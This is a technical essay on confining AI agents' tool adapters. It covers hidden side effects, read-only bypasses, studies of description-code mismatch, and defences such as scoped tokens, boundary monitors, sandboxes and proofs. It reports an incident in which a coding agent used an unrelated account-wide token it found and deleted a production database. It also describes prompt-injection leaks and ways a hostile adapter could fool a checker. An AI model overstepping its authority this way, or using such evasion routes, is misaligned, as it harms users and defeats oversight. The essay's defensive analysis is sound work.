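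An update can also remove something. According to Zendesk's *Creating and updating tickets*, setting the `collaborators` field of an existing ticket replaces everyone already in it. If an adapter uses that field for an action meant to add one person, it removes all the others. The separate `additional_collaborators` field adds people, but the adapter's author has to know to use it. Zendesk emails the collaborators about the update in either case.

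Leaks through link previews are harder to notice because the recipient may never click anything. Some messaging services fetch any web address in a message to show a preview of the page. The fetch reveals the address to the site's owner, so an injected instruction can leak private data by having the model put it in the address, even when the message is in a private channel. The adapter should switch previews off or allow links only to listed sites.

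An organisation's own automation rules raise a different problem, because no API documentation can list them. Suppose a help desk administrator has written a rule that forwards a ticket to an outside law firm whenever a comment contains the word "lawsuit". A reply containing that word now sends the whole ticket outside the company. The adapter's author would need to read that account's rules, and somebody would have to recheck the adapter whenever an administrator edits them.

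### Read-only operations that write

Several MCP servers for databases have tried to enforce read-only access by inspecting the text of each query. One relied on checking that the query began with `SELECT`, the SQL keyword for reading, but the string could contain further queries, as OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* explains. ProxySQL, which sits between applications and their databases, offered a tool named `run_sql_readonly`. According to Sawicki's *CVE-2026-48774*, the tool compared the query text with a weak list of forbidden statements, then ran the original text on a connection that allowed several statements at once.

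DBHub, another database server, had an explicit read-only mode. Kim and Kang found that version 0.22.2 changed a database in that mode, while version 0.22.6 rejected the same call in all five runs. The two versions' tool descriptions did not differ in any relevant way.

A list of forbidden statements prevents writes to a database only if it covers every way of writing. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) describes a list in the company's own PostgreSQL server that missed some, which allowed changes to data. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) reported a more serious failure of the same check, in which a crafted query could run operating-system commands on the host machines of databases that customers ran themselves.

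The strongest control AWS recommends is a dedicated database account that can read only the necessary tables, with read-only transactions enforced at the account level. The database then applies these limits regardless of the text it receives. AWS still keeps the list as a second layer.

This transfers trust to the permission system, whose labels can be misleading too. In Kubernetes, which runs software in containers across many machines, monitoring tools routinely received read permission on a resource called `nodes/proxy` to collect performance figures (Kubernetes, 2026). That read permission alone let a caller run commands in any container on machines it could reach.

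The cause was how the kubelet translated web requests into permissions. It treated HTTP GET requests, which normally retrieve data, as reads. A WebSocket, a two-way connection over the web, also begins with a GET request. The kubelet approved that request as a read, then carried out the commands that followed without checking for write permission.

Kubernetes now has separate permissions for metrics and statistics, and a monitoring adapter should request only those. The old permission, `nodes/proxy`, still works because the kubelet falls back to it for compatibility, so an adapter that holds it keeps its excess authority until someone changes its role.

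### Retries and half-finished actions

An adapter that retries after a timeout can create duplicates. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller attaches so that the server can recognise a second attempt. According to Google's *Create events*, a program can choose its own event identifier, which prevents a duplicate if the operation fails after the calendar has stored the event. However, Google doesn't guarantee that it will detect a clash of identifiers when the event is created, so duplicates are still possible.

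Microsoft's calendar API has an optional field called `transactionId`. Practical 365's *Add, Update, Cancel, and Remove Calendar Events* explains that including it stops an app from creating the same event several times. The call works without the field, so the adapter's author has to add it deliberately.

The adapter must create the key once for each request, save it before the first attempt and reuse it on every retry, because a fresh key for each attempt would give no protection. Even a correct key can fail if the model does the retrying. If the adapter times out and reports to the model that the action failed, the model may request the action again, and the adapter will treat this as a new request with a new key. The adapter should instead report that the outcome is unknown and check whether the event exists before it accepts another attempt.

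Actions that need more than one call can also stop halfway. For example, a code-hosting API might create every repository as public and require a second call to make it private. An adapter that creates the repository, uploads the code and then restricts access will expose the code for a few seconds every time. If the last call fails, the code stays public. The adapter should instead create an empty repository, restrict it, confirm the restriction and only then upload anything. A failure at any point then leaves either an empty repository or a private one. More generally, an adapter should order its calls so that a crash after any of them doesn't break the action's limit.

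### Responses that reveal too much

An action such as `is_free(time)` is meant to return only yes or no. To find the answer, the adapter might fetch calendar events, which Google represents as records with fields for title, description, location and guests. If the adapter returns a whole record, the model receives data it was never meant to have, as in the phone-number check.

An API call can also return deleted data. Google keeps the title and location of a cancelled event on the organiser's calendar so that the organiser can restore it, and a program that fetches the event by its identifier still receives them. An action meant to show only current appointments must therefore check each event's status as well as limit the fields it returns.

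The adapter should build a new response containing only the permitted fields. Deleting the known sensitive fields from the API's response is less safe, because any field the author overlooked will pass through. Error messages can also leak information. A database error may include the value that caused it. Separate messages for "no such ticket" and "not in your queue" would let an agent find out which ticket numbers exist, so one fixed message for both is safer.

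### Why functional tests pass

A functional test makes a request and checks that the intended effect *e* occurs. This shows that *e* ∈ *E*(*f*(*a*), *s*) for one action *a* in one state *s*, but soundness depends on every effect, for all actions and states. For example, an adapter that posts the right comment and also emails it to every customer passes a test that checks only for the comment.

| Action | Check that passes | What the check misses |
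|---|---|---|
| Reply to ticket 7321 | The comment is on the ticket | Dana received a copy |
| Create a repository | It exists and has the right name | Anyone can read it |
| Add a collaborator | The new person is on the ticket | The previous collaborators are gone |
| Run a read-only query | The correct rows come back | The same text also renamed a table |
| Ask whether 3 pm is free | The answer is correct | The model also received the guest list |

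The read-only query in the table resembles a live test of ProxySQL described in Red Hat's bug tracker. The tool reported success for the harmless first statement. Only inspecting the database directly showed that one of its tables had been renamed, so a test that relied on the tool's response would have passed.

It helps to test that the adapter refuses forbidden requests, but the PostgreSQL server would have passed an obvious test of this kind. Datadog Security Labs show that a simple read worked and that PostgreSQL rejected a plain attempt to delete all the tables. A careful tester who tried both would have had good reason to think the read-only limit held. The failure appeared only when one string contained several statements.

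A better test checks for unintended effects. For the help desk, testers could set up an account with several users whose mailboxes they can read. They would post replies containing mentions, links and commands, and compare the whole account before and after each reply. Any new email outside the requester's mailbox would be a failure. This test could find Dana's copy, although it would try only some of the texts an attacker might choose.

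The test also has to run against the real service. Developers often use a mock, a stand-in server they write themselves to keep tests fast and harmless. A mock has only the effects its developer knew to include, so it reproduces *Ê* instead of *E* and won't email Dana unless the developer already knows about mentions. Recording the adapter's outgoing requests, as Kim and Kang did for GitHub's server, can reveal a missing `private` field but not how a help desk will respond to an @ sign in the text.

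## How often adapter code departs from its description

A test against a live service covers one adapter at a time. To measure how common mismatches are, two large studies in the first half of 2026 instead used language models to compare the source code of thousands of public MCP servers with the servers' own descriptions. Only one of the studies reports how often the models were wrong.

### Undocumented code in 10,240 servers

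*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, February 2026) reports on 10,240 servers in 36 categories, collected from public marketplaces. Its tool, MCPDiFF, starts from each function in a server's code that nothing else calls and follows the calls to assemble a complete operation, which a language model then summarises. The model also lists the features described in the README and similar files. MCPDiFF numerically compares the meanings of the summaries and the listed features, and calculates how much of what the code does is documented.

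A mismatch here means that the code does something its documentation leaves out. MCPDiFF ignores documented features that the code lacks, because Li and colleagues were looking for hidden behaviour.

| Functionality that matches the documentation | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 5,303 | 51.8% |
| 80% to 100% | 3,544 | 34.6% |
| 40% to 80% | 1,079 | 10.5% |
| Less than 40% | 314 | 3.1% |

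Li and colleagues count the last two rows, 13.6% of servers, as substantial mismatches. For example, the documentation for `zerops-mcp` describes read-only access to GitHub, but its code has a function that changes user information. The documentation for `longport-mcp`, which connects to a trading service, leaves out the functions that submit and cancel orders.

It is hard to say what a low score means for an agent. A function missing from the README may still appear in the tool list that the server sends, in which case the README is merely incomplete. MCPDiFF can also count code that no agent can request. In `mcpx-py`, Li and colleagues found an undocumented function that can kill any process on the machine, but they don't show that the server offers it as a tool.

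The size of a project may matter too. Only 4 of the 19 servers (21%) with at least 10,000 GitHub stars fully matched their descriptions, compared with 53.5% of those with fewer than 10. Perhaps a README for a large project can't list everything the code does.

A more basic problem is that Li and colleagues report no comparison of MCPDiFF's scores with human judgements, so its error rate is unknown. I read the 13.6% as the share of servers that deserve a closer look.

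### Checking tools one by one

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, published a more precise study in June. They compared the code of each tool with what the model sees, which is the tool's name, schema and written description. They call a tool inconsistent if

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim,

where Φ stands for what the tool does and Ψ for its side effects, as the description claims them and as the code produces them. The condition on side effects resembles the soundness formula, with the description in place of the stated limit *B*. But the study works out Ψ_act by reading code, so it corresponds to the predicted effects *Ê* and not to the actual effects *E*.

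The detector DCIChecker gathers a tool's main function, the project's own helper functions up to three calls deep, and any sensitive calls, such as those that delete files or use the network. It then asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether the description and code are consistent and, in a separate prompt, whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, it uses a third prompt to decide.

The wording of the question strongly affected the results. On a sample of real tools, the model found only 47% of the mismatches when asked to confirm consistency. When asked to look for inconsistency, it found every mismatch, but about a fifth of its reports were false alarms.

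Shi and colleagues ran DCIChecker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. It could not check the 2,170 tools that had no description. It flagged 1,907 of the other 17,030 as inconsistent, which is 11.2% of the tools it could check and 9.93% of all tools. 35% of servers had at least one inconsistent tool, though 183 servers accounted for 60% of the cases.

To validate these results, Shi and colleagues sampled 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed. Two authors judged each tool independently, and a senior researcher resolved disagreements. They found that eight of the flagged tools were consistent and five of the passed tools were inconsistent. Precision, the share of flagged tools that were inconsistent, was therefore 96.0%, and recall, the share of inconsistent tools that DCIChecker flagged, was 97.5%.

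The recall figure is probably too high for the full collection, because half of the sample came from flagged tools, whereas DCIChecker flagged only about one in nine overall. In the sample, 2.5% of the tools it passed were inconsistent. At that rate, it would have missed about 378 inconsistent tools among the 15,123 it passed in the full collection. It correctly flagged about 1,831, so its recall would be roughly 83%, and about 13% of the described tools would be inconsistent. Five errors are too few for a precise correction, and the sample is compatible with a recall anywhere from 68% to 94%.

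Some of the confirmed cases would make a confinement claim false. One tool is described as converting PDF files locally, but its code uploads them to an external service. Another is described as only echoing a message, but it adds a secret key from the server's environment to its reply. A third saves generated code to a file, as described, but also makes the file executable.

### Why the two rates can't be compared

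Li and colleagues' February figure, 13.6%, is a share of servers, while Shi and colleagues' June figure, 9.93%, is a share of tools, so the two don't show that mismatches fell. Shi and colleagues also give a figure for servers, 35%, but it isn't comparable either, because it includes every server with at least one inconsistent tool. Li and colleagues counted a server only if at least a fifth of its functionality had no match in the documentation.

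The studies also compared the code with different texts. A tool can have an accurate description and a poor README, or the reverse. DCIChecker, which covered only Python, counts cases where promised behavior is missing from the code, and MCPDiFF doesn't.

To compare the detectors directly, Shi and colleagues built their own version of MCPDiFF because they could find no usable public one. It caught 90 of the 197 real mismatches in their sample. On artificial examples, it caught 38 of 40 undeclared data leaks but only 11 of 40 exaggerated claims, roughly as expected from its design.

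The choice of servers can change a rate considerably, even when the method is identical. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examines safety hints, optional labels that a server can use to mark a tool as read-only or destructive. In a random draw of 195 servers, 58.8% of tools had no such labels, compared with 41.5% in an earlier hand-picked sample.

### Which mismatches matter for confinement

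Shi and colleagues divide mismatches into seven types and illustrate most of them with a tool described as "search local files by name". Their types cover both security and usability:

| Type | What the code does in the example | Effect on confinement |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Also searches cloud storage | Reaches data outside the limit |
| Different function | Deletes the file | Causes a forbidden effect |
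| Undeclared change | Opens the folder's permissions to everyone | Causes a forbidden effect |
| Undeclared data flow | Uploads the search terms | Leaks data |
| Heavy resource use | Indexes the whole disk first | Matters if the limit covers cost |
| Exaggerated claim | Searches local files only, though the description also promises cloud files | None, unless the missing part is a safeguard |
| Vague description | Searches files, though the description says only "process local files" | Leaves no clear limit to check |

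Functional mismatches made up 75.2% of the cases and undeclared side effects 24.8% (about 470 tools). The side-effect figure is only a rough guide to the danger because it includes tools that merely use too much disk space and leaves out undeclared functions. Shi and colleagues also counted each case only under its main type.

Exaggerated claims were the most common type of mismatch, at 35.4%. Most are a nuisance because they lead an agent to pick a tool that can't do the job. But one tool for submitting orders to a financial exchange was described as requiring a user to approve each order, when its code submitted them immediately. A designer who relied on that description would have left out a separate approval step. A missing safeguard is as dangerous as a hidden function, but MCPDiFF ignores this kind of mismatch by design.

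A safeguard can also exist in the code and still not work. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a study of destructive MCP tools, has a category for servers that ask the user for confirmation but go ahead anyway if the client software can't display the question. The description is then accurate only with clients that can display it.

*Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the reliability of 575 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a task. It confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies but, unlike MCPDiFF, left out most undocumented capabilities as typically benign. That makes sense for judging whether the agent finishes its task, but when the goal is confinement, undocumented capabilities are among the first things to look for.

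Fan and colleagues also found that some models handled faulty skills much better than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the faulty skill and failed in 30% of runs, compared with 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But a model can only work around a problem it notices. If a tool returns the right answer and also uploads the user's file, the model has no reason to try anything else.

### Descriptions are not limits

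A tool can match its description and still be unsound. The official Git server's `git_add` tool stages files, which means marking them for inclusion in the next saved version. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that the tool could stage a file from outside the repository, and that a later comparison would then return the file's contents to the agent. "Stages files" accurately describes this behaviour, but the tool violates a limit that the description doesn't state.

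Huang and colleagues therefore tested tools against a limit on folder access instead of a description. For each tool, their system inferred which folders it needed and planted a fake credential file outside them. It then ran the tool to see whether the response would include the file's contents. It repeated the attack inside a sandbox that enforced the inferred limit, and checked that normal use still worked there. This confirmed 150 vulnerable cases. The count doesn't show how common such cases are, because the researchers selected promising candidates from a catalogue of 21,097 servers. A language model drafted the limits, so they may differ from what a designer would have chosen.

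The optional safety hints, which could state limits in a form that software can check, contain little information in practice. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a census of 98,291 tools on public servers. The hint for destructive operations was present on 65.8% of them, but most of those tools were also marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. Only 12.9% of all tools had a hint that applied, and 3.1% were marked destructive. The census didn't involve calling the tools, so it can't show whether the labels were true.

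A match between description and code also doesn't show what a remote API will do. The code of the help desk's adapter matches the description "posts a comment visible to the requester", yet Dana still receives a copy. Software libraries pose a similar problem. At the depth where DCIChecker stops following calls, 43% of the calls it found led to external libraries, whose code it doesn't collect.

The rates also come from public servers, whose developers often want to offer strangers as many functions as possible. Someone building a confined adapter starts from a short list of actions and their limits, which should leave fewer places for undeclared behaviour. But only one or two people may ever read a private adapter's code. Neither study measured adapters of this kind, so a team can't take 10% or 13% as the chance that its own adapter is faulty. The studies are still a good reason not to accept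 a description as evidence that the code is sound.

### The code around the tools

Before a request reaches a tool, other code parses the model's output, selects the tool, prepares its arguments and checks permissions. Researchers who study agent security usually assume this code is correct. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, published in June by Zhang and colleagues, audits it in OpenClaw, where all of it runs with the user's full privileges.

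Of 446 vulnerabilities that the project disclosed between the end of January and the middle of May 2026, 146 were of high or critical severity. The largest class was authorisation bypasses, with 77 cases. Others let a file path escape its permitted folder or let an argument run as a command. These are ordinary software faults, but they occur in code that sits between an untrusted model and the user's files and credentials.

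Standard security scanners found few of them. Zhang and colleagues wrote additional rules based on the 229 vulnerabilities disclosed before April, then tested them on the 217 disclosed later:

| Scanner | Found with standard rules | Found with added rules |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The scoring was generous, since any warning in a file that the eventual fix changed counted as a success. On the current OpenClaw code, each scanner with the added rules produced at least about 3,500 warnings. A reviewer checked 25 from each and judged only 6 of the 50 to be correct. The audit tested only OpenClaw, and a collection of known vulnerabilities can't be used to estimate what share of such code is faulty. Still, a team can't assume the code around its adapter is safe just because a scanner reports nothing.

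The rules worked least well on faults that depend on what the programmer intended. A list of forbidden values with one entry missing looks like a complete list, and even with the added rules the scanners caught only 37.5% and 50% of such cases. A scanner would have the same difficulty with the help desk's missing queue check, because code that comments on any ticket looks normal unless it is compared with the written limit.

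## Ways to limit what a faulty adapter can do

Reviewers can miss a fault when they read an adapter's code or description, so a team may prefer a design in which fewer faults matter. The team can give the adapter a weaker credential, check the calls it makes, replace most of its code with a table, or prove that it stays within its limits. Each technique removes something from the trusted base and adds something else. The techniques differ most in how they handle the @mention that copies Dana into a customer's ticket.

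### Credentials for one task and one ticket

The help desk's token opens all 12,000 tickets because an administrator issued it once for every future task. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, an architecture from the network company Cloudflare, proposes a new credential for each run:

1. Somebody writes a template for a kind of task, such as answering tickets in one queue.
2. When a run starts, an access engine keeps only the permissions that the template and the person or service behind the run have in common. Nothing can raise this ceiling during the run.
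3. A broker exchanges the agent service's broad identity for a credential that stays under the ceiling and expires with the task.
4. The software around the model holds a secret key, and each call needs a fresh proof made with that key. A thief who copies only the token can't use it.

Two existing standards provide much of this protection. OAuth token exchange lets a service trade a broad token for a narrower one, and DPoP has the caller sign a proof for each call. But the proof covers only the call's method and address. In `POST /tickets/7316/comments`, it fixes the ticket number but not the comment's text or the `visible_to` field, which are in the body. Silverlock therefore has the adapter build the complete request and freeze it, so that the access engine approves exactly what the adapter will send. The adapter stays in the trusted base for this step because only its own code ensures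 that it sends the frozen version.

A credential stops more faults when it covers fewer tickets. If one token covers a queue of 40 tickets, the API refuses a comment on ticket 9020, which is outside the queue, but accepts a reply meant for 7316 that the adapter posts on 7318 by mistake. If each ticket has its own token, the software that receives the agent's request can give the adapter only the token for 7316, and the API refuses the reply on 7318 too. But the team then has to trust the code that issues the tokens and picks the right one, as well as the API's own checks.

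### What an account-wide token permitted

In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, quoted in a news report in the AI Incident Database, wrote that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an unrelated API token and used it to make one call, which deleted the volume and its backups in nine seconds.

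Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token was in a file on the user's machine and gave access to everything in the account. The agent called `volumeDelete` with the volume's identifier, and the API deleted the volume immediately, whereas a deletion made in Railway's web dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. The call also made the backups look unavailable, although Railway kept separate copies for disasters. Tom's Hardware reproduces Crane's announcement of 27 April that Railway had recovered the data.

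This agent called the API directly, without an adapter, so premise 4, that the agent has no other route to the outside, was false. The case still shows how much a single credential can permit. Railway also offered tokens for one workspace or one project, and a user could restrict a project token to one environment. A token limited to staging should have prevented the agent from reaching the production volume. Abdelwahab admits that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required.

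Even the narrowest of these tokens might allow more than a designer wants. Abdelwahab distinguishes them by the part of the account they give access to and doesn't mention one that can restart a service but not delete its data. Railway's more detailed permissions belong to a separate login system for third-party apps. The help desk could have the opposite problem if its tokens separate reading from commenting but always cover every ticket. A limit such as "tickets in this queue" is even harder to build into a token, because the queue changes during the day and the issuer fixes the token's permissions in advance.

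A team in this position can put its own broker in front of the API. The broker keeps the broad token and issues narrow ones that only it understands. In *Tools Give Models Hands*, petermccannstrain concedes that this moves the broad authority without removing it. An attacker who takes over the broker gets everything. The essay defends the trade because a team can watch one component and change its credentials regularly, which is much harder with a hundred tokens in configuration files. The argument is fair if the broker is simpler than the adapters behind it.

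None of these tokens would stop the @mention, because they all permit the comment that contains it. The earlier calculation found no excess authority in a token that could only read and comment on the 40 tickets, but it counted only operations. If we count effects, that token does have excess authority, because a comment can trigger an email to anyone with a username.

### Checks on what leaves the adapter

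Checking an adapter's output can sometimes show that it turned the agent's request into the wrong call, regardless of who wrote the adapter, while an approval tied to the request can't.

Kairos, the October 2026 system by Hempel and colleagues that mediates at the edge of a virtual machine, treats the model, its tools and every process they start as one untrusted unit. An adapter inside the machine is therefore no more trusted than the model. Three assumptions support the confinement claim:

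1. The channels that the monitor controls are the only ones leading outside.
2. The model's provider doesn't collude with the attacker.
3. The host machine and the monitor are trustworthy and correct.

If these conditions hold, every effect passes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible until the monitor releases it, and nobody outside observes an effect that the monitor blocks.

The assumption about the provider may not be enough, because Kairos logs traffic to the provider but always releases it. A hostile adapter might be able to upload data to an attacker's ordinary account with the same provider, without the provider's collusion. A deployment would have to restrict this channel as well, or run the model inside the machine.

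For every other effect, the monitor applies a policy written by the operator. It refuses anything an explicit rule forbids. It releases an effect if the values that control it, such as a recipient or a command, match values from trusted sources, and if the destination is allowed to receive the data. It defers everything else to an oracle, which can be a person but was a language model in the tests. Meanwhile, the agent can usually keep working. Its file changes go to a copy that the monitor can discard, and a request that would change something outside waits at a proxy while the agent gets a placeholder reply.

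For the help desk, the operator could declare the list of 40 tickets a trusted source. The number 9020 comes from an injected instruction and isn't on the list, so the monitor would defer the comment. But the monitor would release a reply misdirected to ticket 7318, because that number is on the list. The agent's request for 7316 went to an adapter inside the machine and never crossed the boundary, so the monitor can't compare the call with that request. The monitor would probably release the mention too, since the policy would treat the comment's text as content and the help desk may receive customer data. Dana's email starts at the help desk's server, which Kairos doesn't control.

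On the AgentDojo benchmark, Kairos cut the success rate of injected attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. When Hempel and colleagues refused every deferred effect instead of asking the oracle, attacks succeeded about as rarely, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. The policy therefore provided most of the security, and asking the oracle about deferred effects let the agent complete more ordinary tasks. On a benchmark whose attacker rewrites each injection over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded with Kairos and 52.4% without a defence.

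These results are weak evidence about faulty adapters. The benchmarks simulate tools as objects in memory, so Hempel and colleagues wrote an adapter that turned each simulated call into an event for the monitor. The monitor therefore received tool names and arguments that it wouldn't see at a real boundary. The tests also covered injected instructions but not tools that did something other than what the agent requested. The researchers ran each configuration only once. They acknowledge that a policy about files and web requests can express only some of the rules that a policy about named tools can.

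*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) confines each MCP server separately. Each server comes with a manifest, a short file that lists the kinds of access it needs, like the permissions an Android app declares. When the server starts, the user approves specifics, such as one web address or one folder. The server then runs in a container that blocks everything else. The container software and the parts of Linux that isolate it remain in the trusted base.

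A language model can draft the manifests. Bühler and colleagues sent drafts for 96 popular servers to the projects' developers and report that 80.9% were correct. However, 74% of the developers never replied, and the 80.9% appears to come from 17 acceptances and 4 rejections. In a manual comparison of 48 servers, the drafts differed from a person's manifests on 29 of 816 entries. Of these, 23 left out a permission, which could stop a server from working, and 6 added one that the server didn't need.

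Manifests work well against a server that contacts the wrong address. One malicious server for Google Maps secretly switched to another address, and the container blocked the connection. But an attack that redirected cryptocurrency payments got through, because it changed only the parameters of a permitted call. A manifest would stop a help desk adapter from sending copies of replies to its developer's server, but not the comment on ticket 9020 or Dana's copy, because both involve only the help desk's own address.

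*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox with more detailed rules, which cover the method, host and path of each web request. An operator could use it to allow comments on the 40 tickets and nothing else, as long as something updates the rules when the queue changes. The sandbox must decrypt encrypted requests to inspect them, so the adapter has to accept a certificate from the sandbox. When the sandbox decides on a network connection, it copies the destination, checks the copy and uses that copy to open the connection, which guards against changes after the check. Any separate checker for an adapter should work the same way and send the request itself. Otherwise, a hostile adapter could show it one call and make another.

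### Checks on the resulting effect

Dana's email never passes through the adapter, so a check that can detect it has to run elsewhere. The simplest option is to read the ticket before and after each reply, using a separate read-only token. If anything other than one new comment has changed, the checker stops the agent and alerts somebody. This check would find Dana on the copy list even if nobody on the team knew about mentions.

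However, Dana would already have the first email, and the checker would raise a false alarm whenever a colleague edited the ticket at the same moment. If the help desk sends its email through the company's own mail server, a rule there could hold any message about an agent's comment unless it is addressed to the requester. This would prevent the leak, but the mail server and its rule would become part of the trusted base. Both checks would miss a notification sent by text message, because they cover only the places somebody chose to watch.

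Catching the misdirected reply on 7318 before it is sent, or a refund preview that is missing its preview flag, requires a different kind of check that compares the agent's request with the adapter's call. The checker needs a description of the correct call for every action. Once a team has written these descriptions, it may not need a separate program for each action.

### A table instead of a program

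The team can put the right call for each action in a table and have one small program, an interpreter, carry out whichever row the agent requests. If the help desk's API has a plain-text option that turns off mentions, the row for `reply` might be:

| Action | Arguments | Call | Fields | Returned to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `reply` | `ticket`: a number on the current queue list; `text`: up to 2,000 characters | `POST /tickets/{ticket}/comments` | `body` = `text`; `visible_to` = `requester`; `format` = `plain` | "posted", "refused" or "unknown" |

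The interpreter follows the same steps for every row:

1. It looks up the action and refuses any that isn't in the table.
2. It checks each argument against the type in the row.
3. It encodes the arguments and inserts them only in the marked places.
4. It attaches the token and sends the call to the help desk's address, which no row can change.
5. It returns one of the listed answers and discards the rest of the response.

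To check whether `reply` can reach another queue, a reviewer now reads one row instead of tracing through a program. Several earlier faults also become harder to introduce, because a row can't run a command or contact another server, and it returns only what its last column lists.

This technique removes the code for individual actions from the trusted base and adds the interpreter, the table, the queue list and everyone who may edit them. A bug in the interpreter could affect every action, but the interpreter is short and seldom changes. Anderson requires a security mechanism to be small enough to analyze completely, and the interpreter is much more likely to meet that requirement than a large collection of adapters.

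An action can also restrict what the agent can say. In Silverlock's example, a finance agent compares payment records and reports the result to colleagues, but it never writes the message they read. A trusted adapter checks that the result fits a fixed format, which has a status and some totals but no free text. The adapter then stores the result and gives the agent an identifier. The posting action accepts only this identifier and always uses the same channel, so an injected instruction cannot add an account history or a mention to the message. A help desk could similarly let its agent choose from prepared replies, although a person would have to answer unusual questions.

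Tables are less suitable for actions that involve several calls, such as creating a private repository. The calls must go out in a safe order, and there must be a rule for handling a failed call. The designers could add conditions and loops to the table, but the interpreter would grow and the table would gradually become a program in an unfamiliar language. It is probably better to keep the table simple and write a few complicated actions by hand, although their code then goes back into the trusted base.

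A row can also be wrong because it lacks a field, and a reviewer may not notice. The author included `format = plain` only because they knew about mentions. Without that field, the row would look just as complete to a reviewer who had never heard of mentions.

### Proof by refinement

Unlike a test, a proof can cover every action and every state. The usual method is refinement. The team writes a specification that is simple enough to check by reading, then proves that the code never does anything the specification rules out. If a trace is the sequence of events in one run, the code refines the specification when

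traces(code) ⊆ traces(specification).

If the specification allows comments only on tickets in the queue, a proof of refinement establishes that the code never comments anywhere else.

However, code can satisfy this definition and still leak information, as *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (2012) points out. Suppose the specification lets `reply` return any six-digit receipt number. An adapter that returns the last six digits of the customer's phone number refines this specification, because every receipt has six digits, but it gives the model most of the phone number.

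Security researchers call this the refinement paradox, which *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) traces to work by Jacob in 1989. It occurs when a specification leaves a choice open without limiting what the choice may depend on. A malicious developer can exploit this freedom. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) describes code that hides information in how it represents a value, using a difference that the specification ignores.

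Code written in good faith can have the same problem. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an operating system in which one thread may send messages to another but must learn nothing from it. In the specification, sending a message adds it to the receiver's queue if there is room. One version of the code also returns an error when the queue is full, so the receiver can signal to the sender by filling and emptying its queue. A standard proof that this version matches the specification still succeeds, because it compares only the contents of the queues. An adapter's error messages can leak information in the same way.

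Sun and colleagues' method adds the condition that whenever a step in the code changes what a thread can observe, a matching step in the specification must change it too, and the security policy must treat both steps alike. They applied the method to the messaging part of ARINC 653, a safety standard for operating systems. They found that two covert channels known from the single-core version also existed in the multicore version, then proved a revised design secure.

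According to *Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels* (2017), protection against leaks carries over from the specification to the code without extra proof if the code adds no events or stored data. Otherwise, the developers must also prove that the additions are safe. Most adapters would need this extra proof because they keep logs, retry counters or open connections that the specification doesn't mention.

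### Properties that survive translation

Secure compilation deals with a closely related problem. A compiler translates a program from one language to another, and an attacker working in the second language may be able to do things that were impossible in the first. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) examines which properties of the original program survive translation, whatever code runs alongside the compiled program.

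Let *C*[*P*] be a program *P* running with some other code *C*, and let *P*↓ be the translation of *P*. A property is a set of allowed traces. *P* has the property robustly if *C*[*P*] produces only allowed traces for every possible *C*. Abate and colleagues prove that a translation preserves all such properties exactly when the following holds:

If *C*′[*P*↓] can produce a trace *t* for some *C*′ in the target language, then *C*[*P*] can also produce *t* for some *C* in the source language.

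In other words, anything an attacker can cause after translation must also have been possible before it. For an adapter, *P* is the set of narrow actions as the designers defined them, *P*↓ is the adapter, and *C* is the agent, which may request anything. The @mention fails this test because a reply containing Dana's username sends her an email through the adapter, which no reply can do under the definition of `reply`.

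Abate and colleagues also prove that passing the test isn't enough to protect secrets. In their counterexample, private variables become readable after translation. The test checks one run at a time, and in any single run an attacker could have produced the same output before translation by guessing the secret correctly. Checking confidentiality requires comparing two runs. For `check_phone`, the model must receive the same answer for any two customers whose numbers end in the same four digits, even if the other digits differ.

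This version of the theory assumes that events look the same before and after translation, but adapters turn a `reply` into a web request. *Fully Abstract and Robust Compilation and How to Reconcile the Two, Abstractly* (2020) uses a function that translates the property as well as the program. For the help desk, somebody would have to decide what "only the requester sees the reply" means for API calls. If they translate it as `visible_to = requester`, the proof can succeed even though Dana still receives a copy. The translation of the property therefore belongs in the trusted base.

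Proving a translator correct for every input can be a lot of work. Translation validation instead checks each result as the translator produces it. For example, when the agent requests a reply on ticket 7316, the validator receives both the request and the adapter's proposed call. It allows the call only if the address contains 7316, the ticket is in the queue, the body matches the text in the request and every other field has the required value. The validator then replaces the adapter in the trusted base, which is worthwhile if the validator is much simpler. It would hardly be simpler for `reply`, but it could be for an adapter that plans a long series of calls or one written by a language model.

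### Where the proof stops

An adapter's developers can prove only that the predicted effects, *Ê*, stay within the limit, and *Ê* comes from their own model of the remote API. If their model of the help desk includes mentions, they will discover the problem before anyone uses the original adapter, because they won't be able to prove it sound. If the model leaves mentions out, the proof will succeed even though Dana will still get the email.

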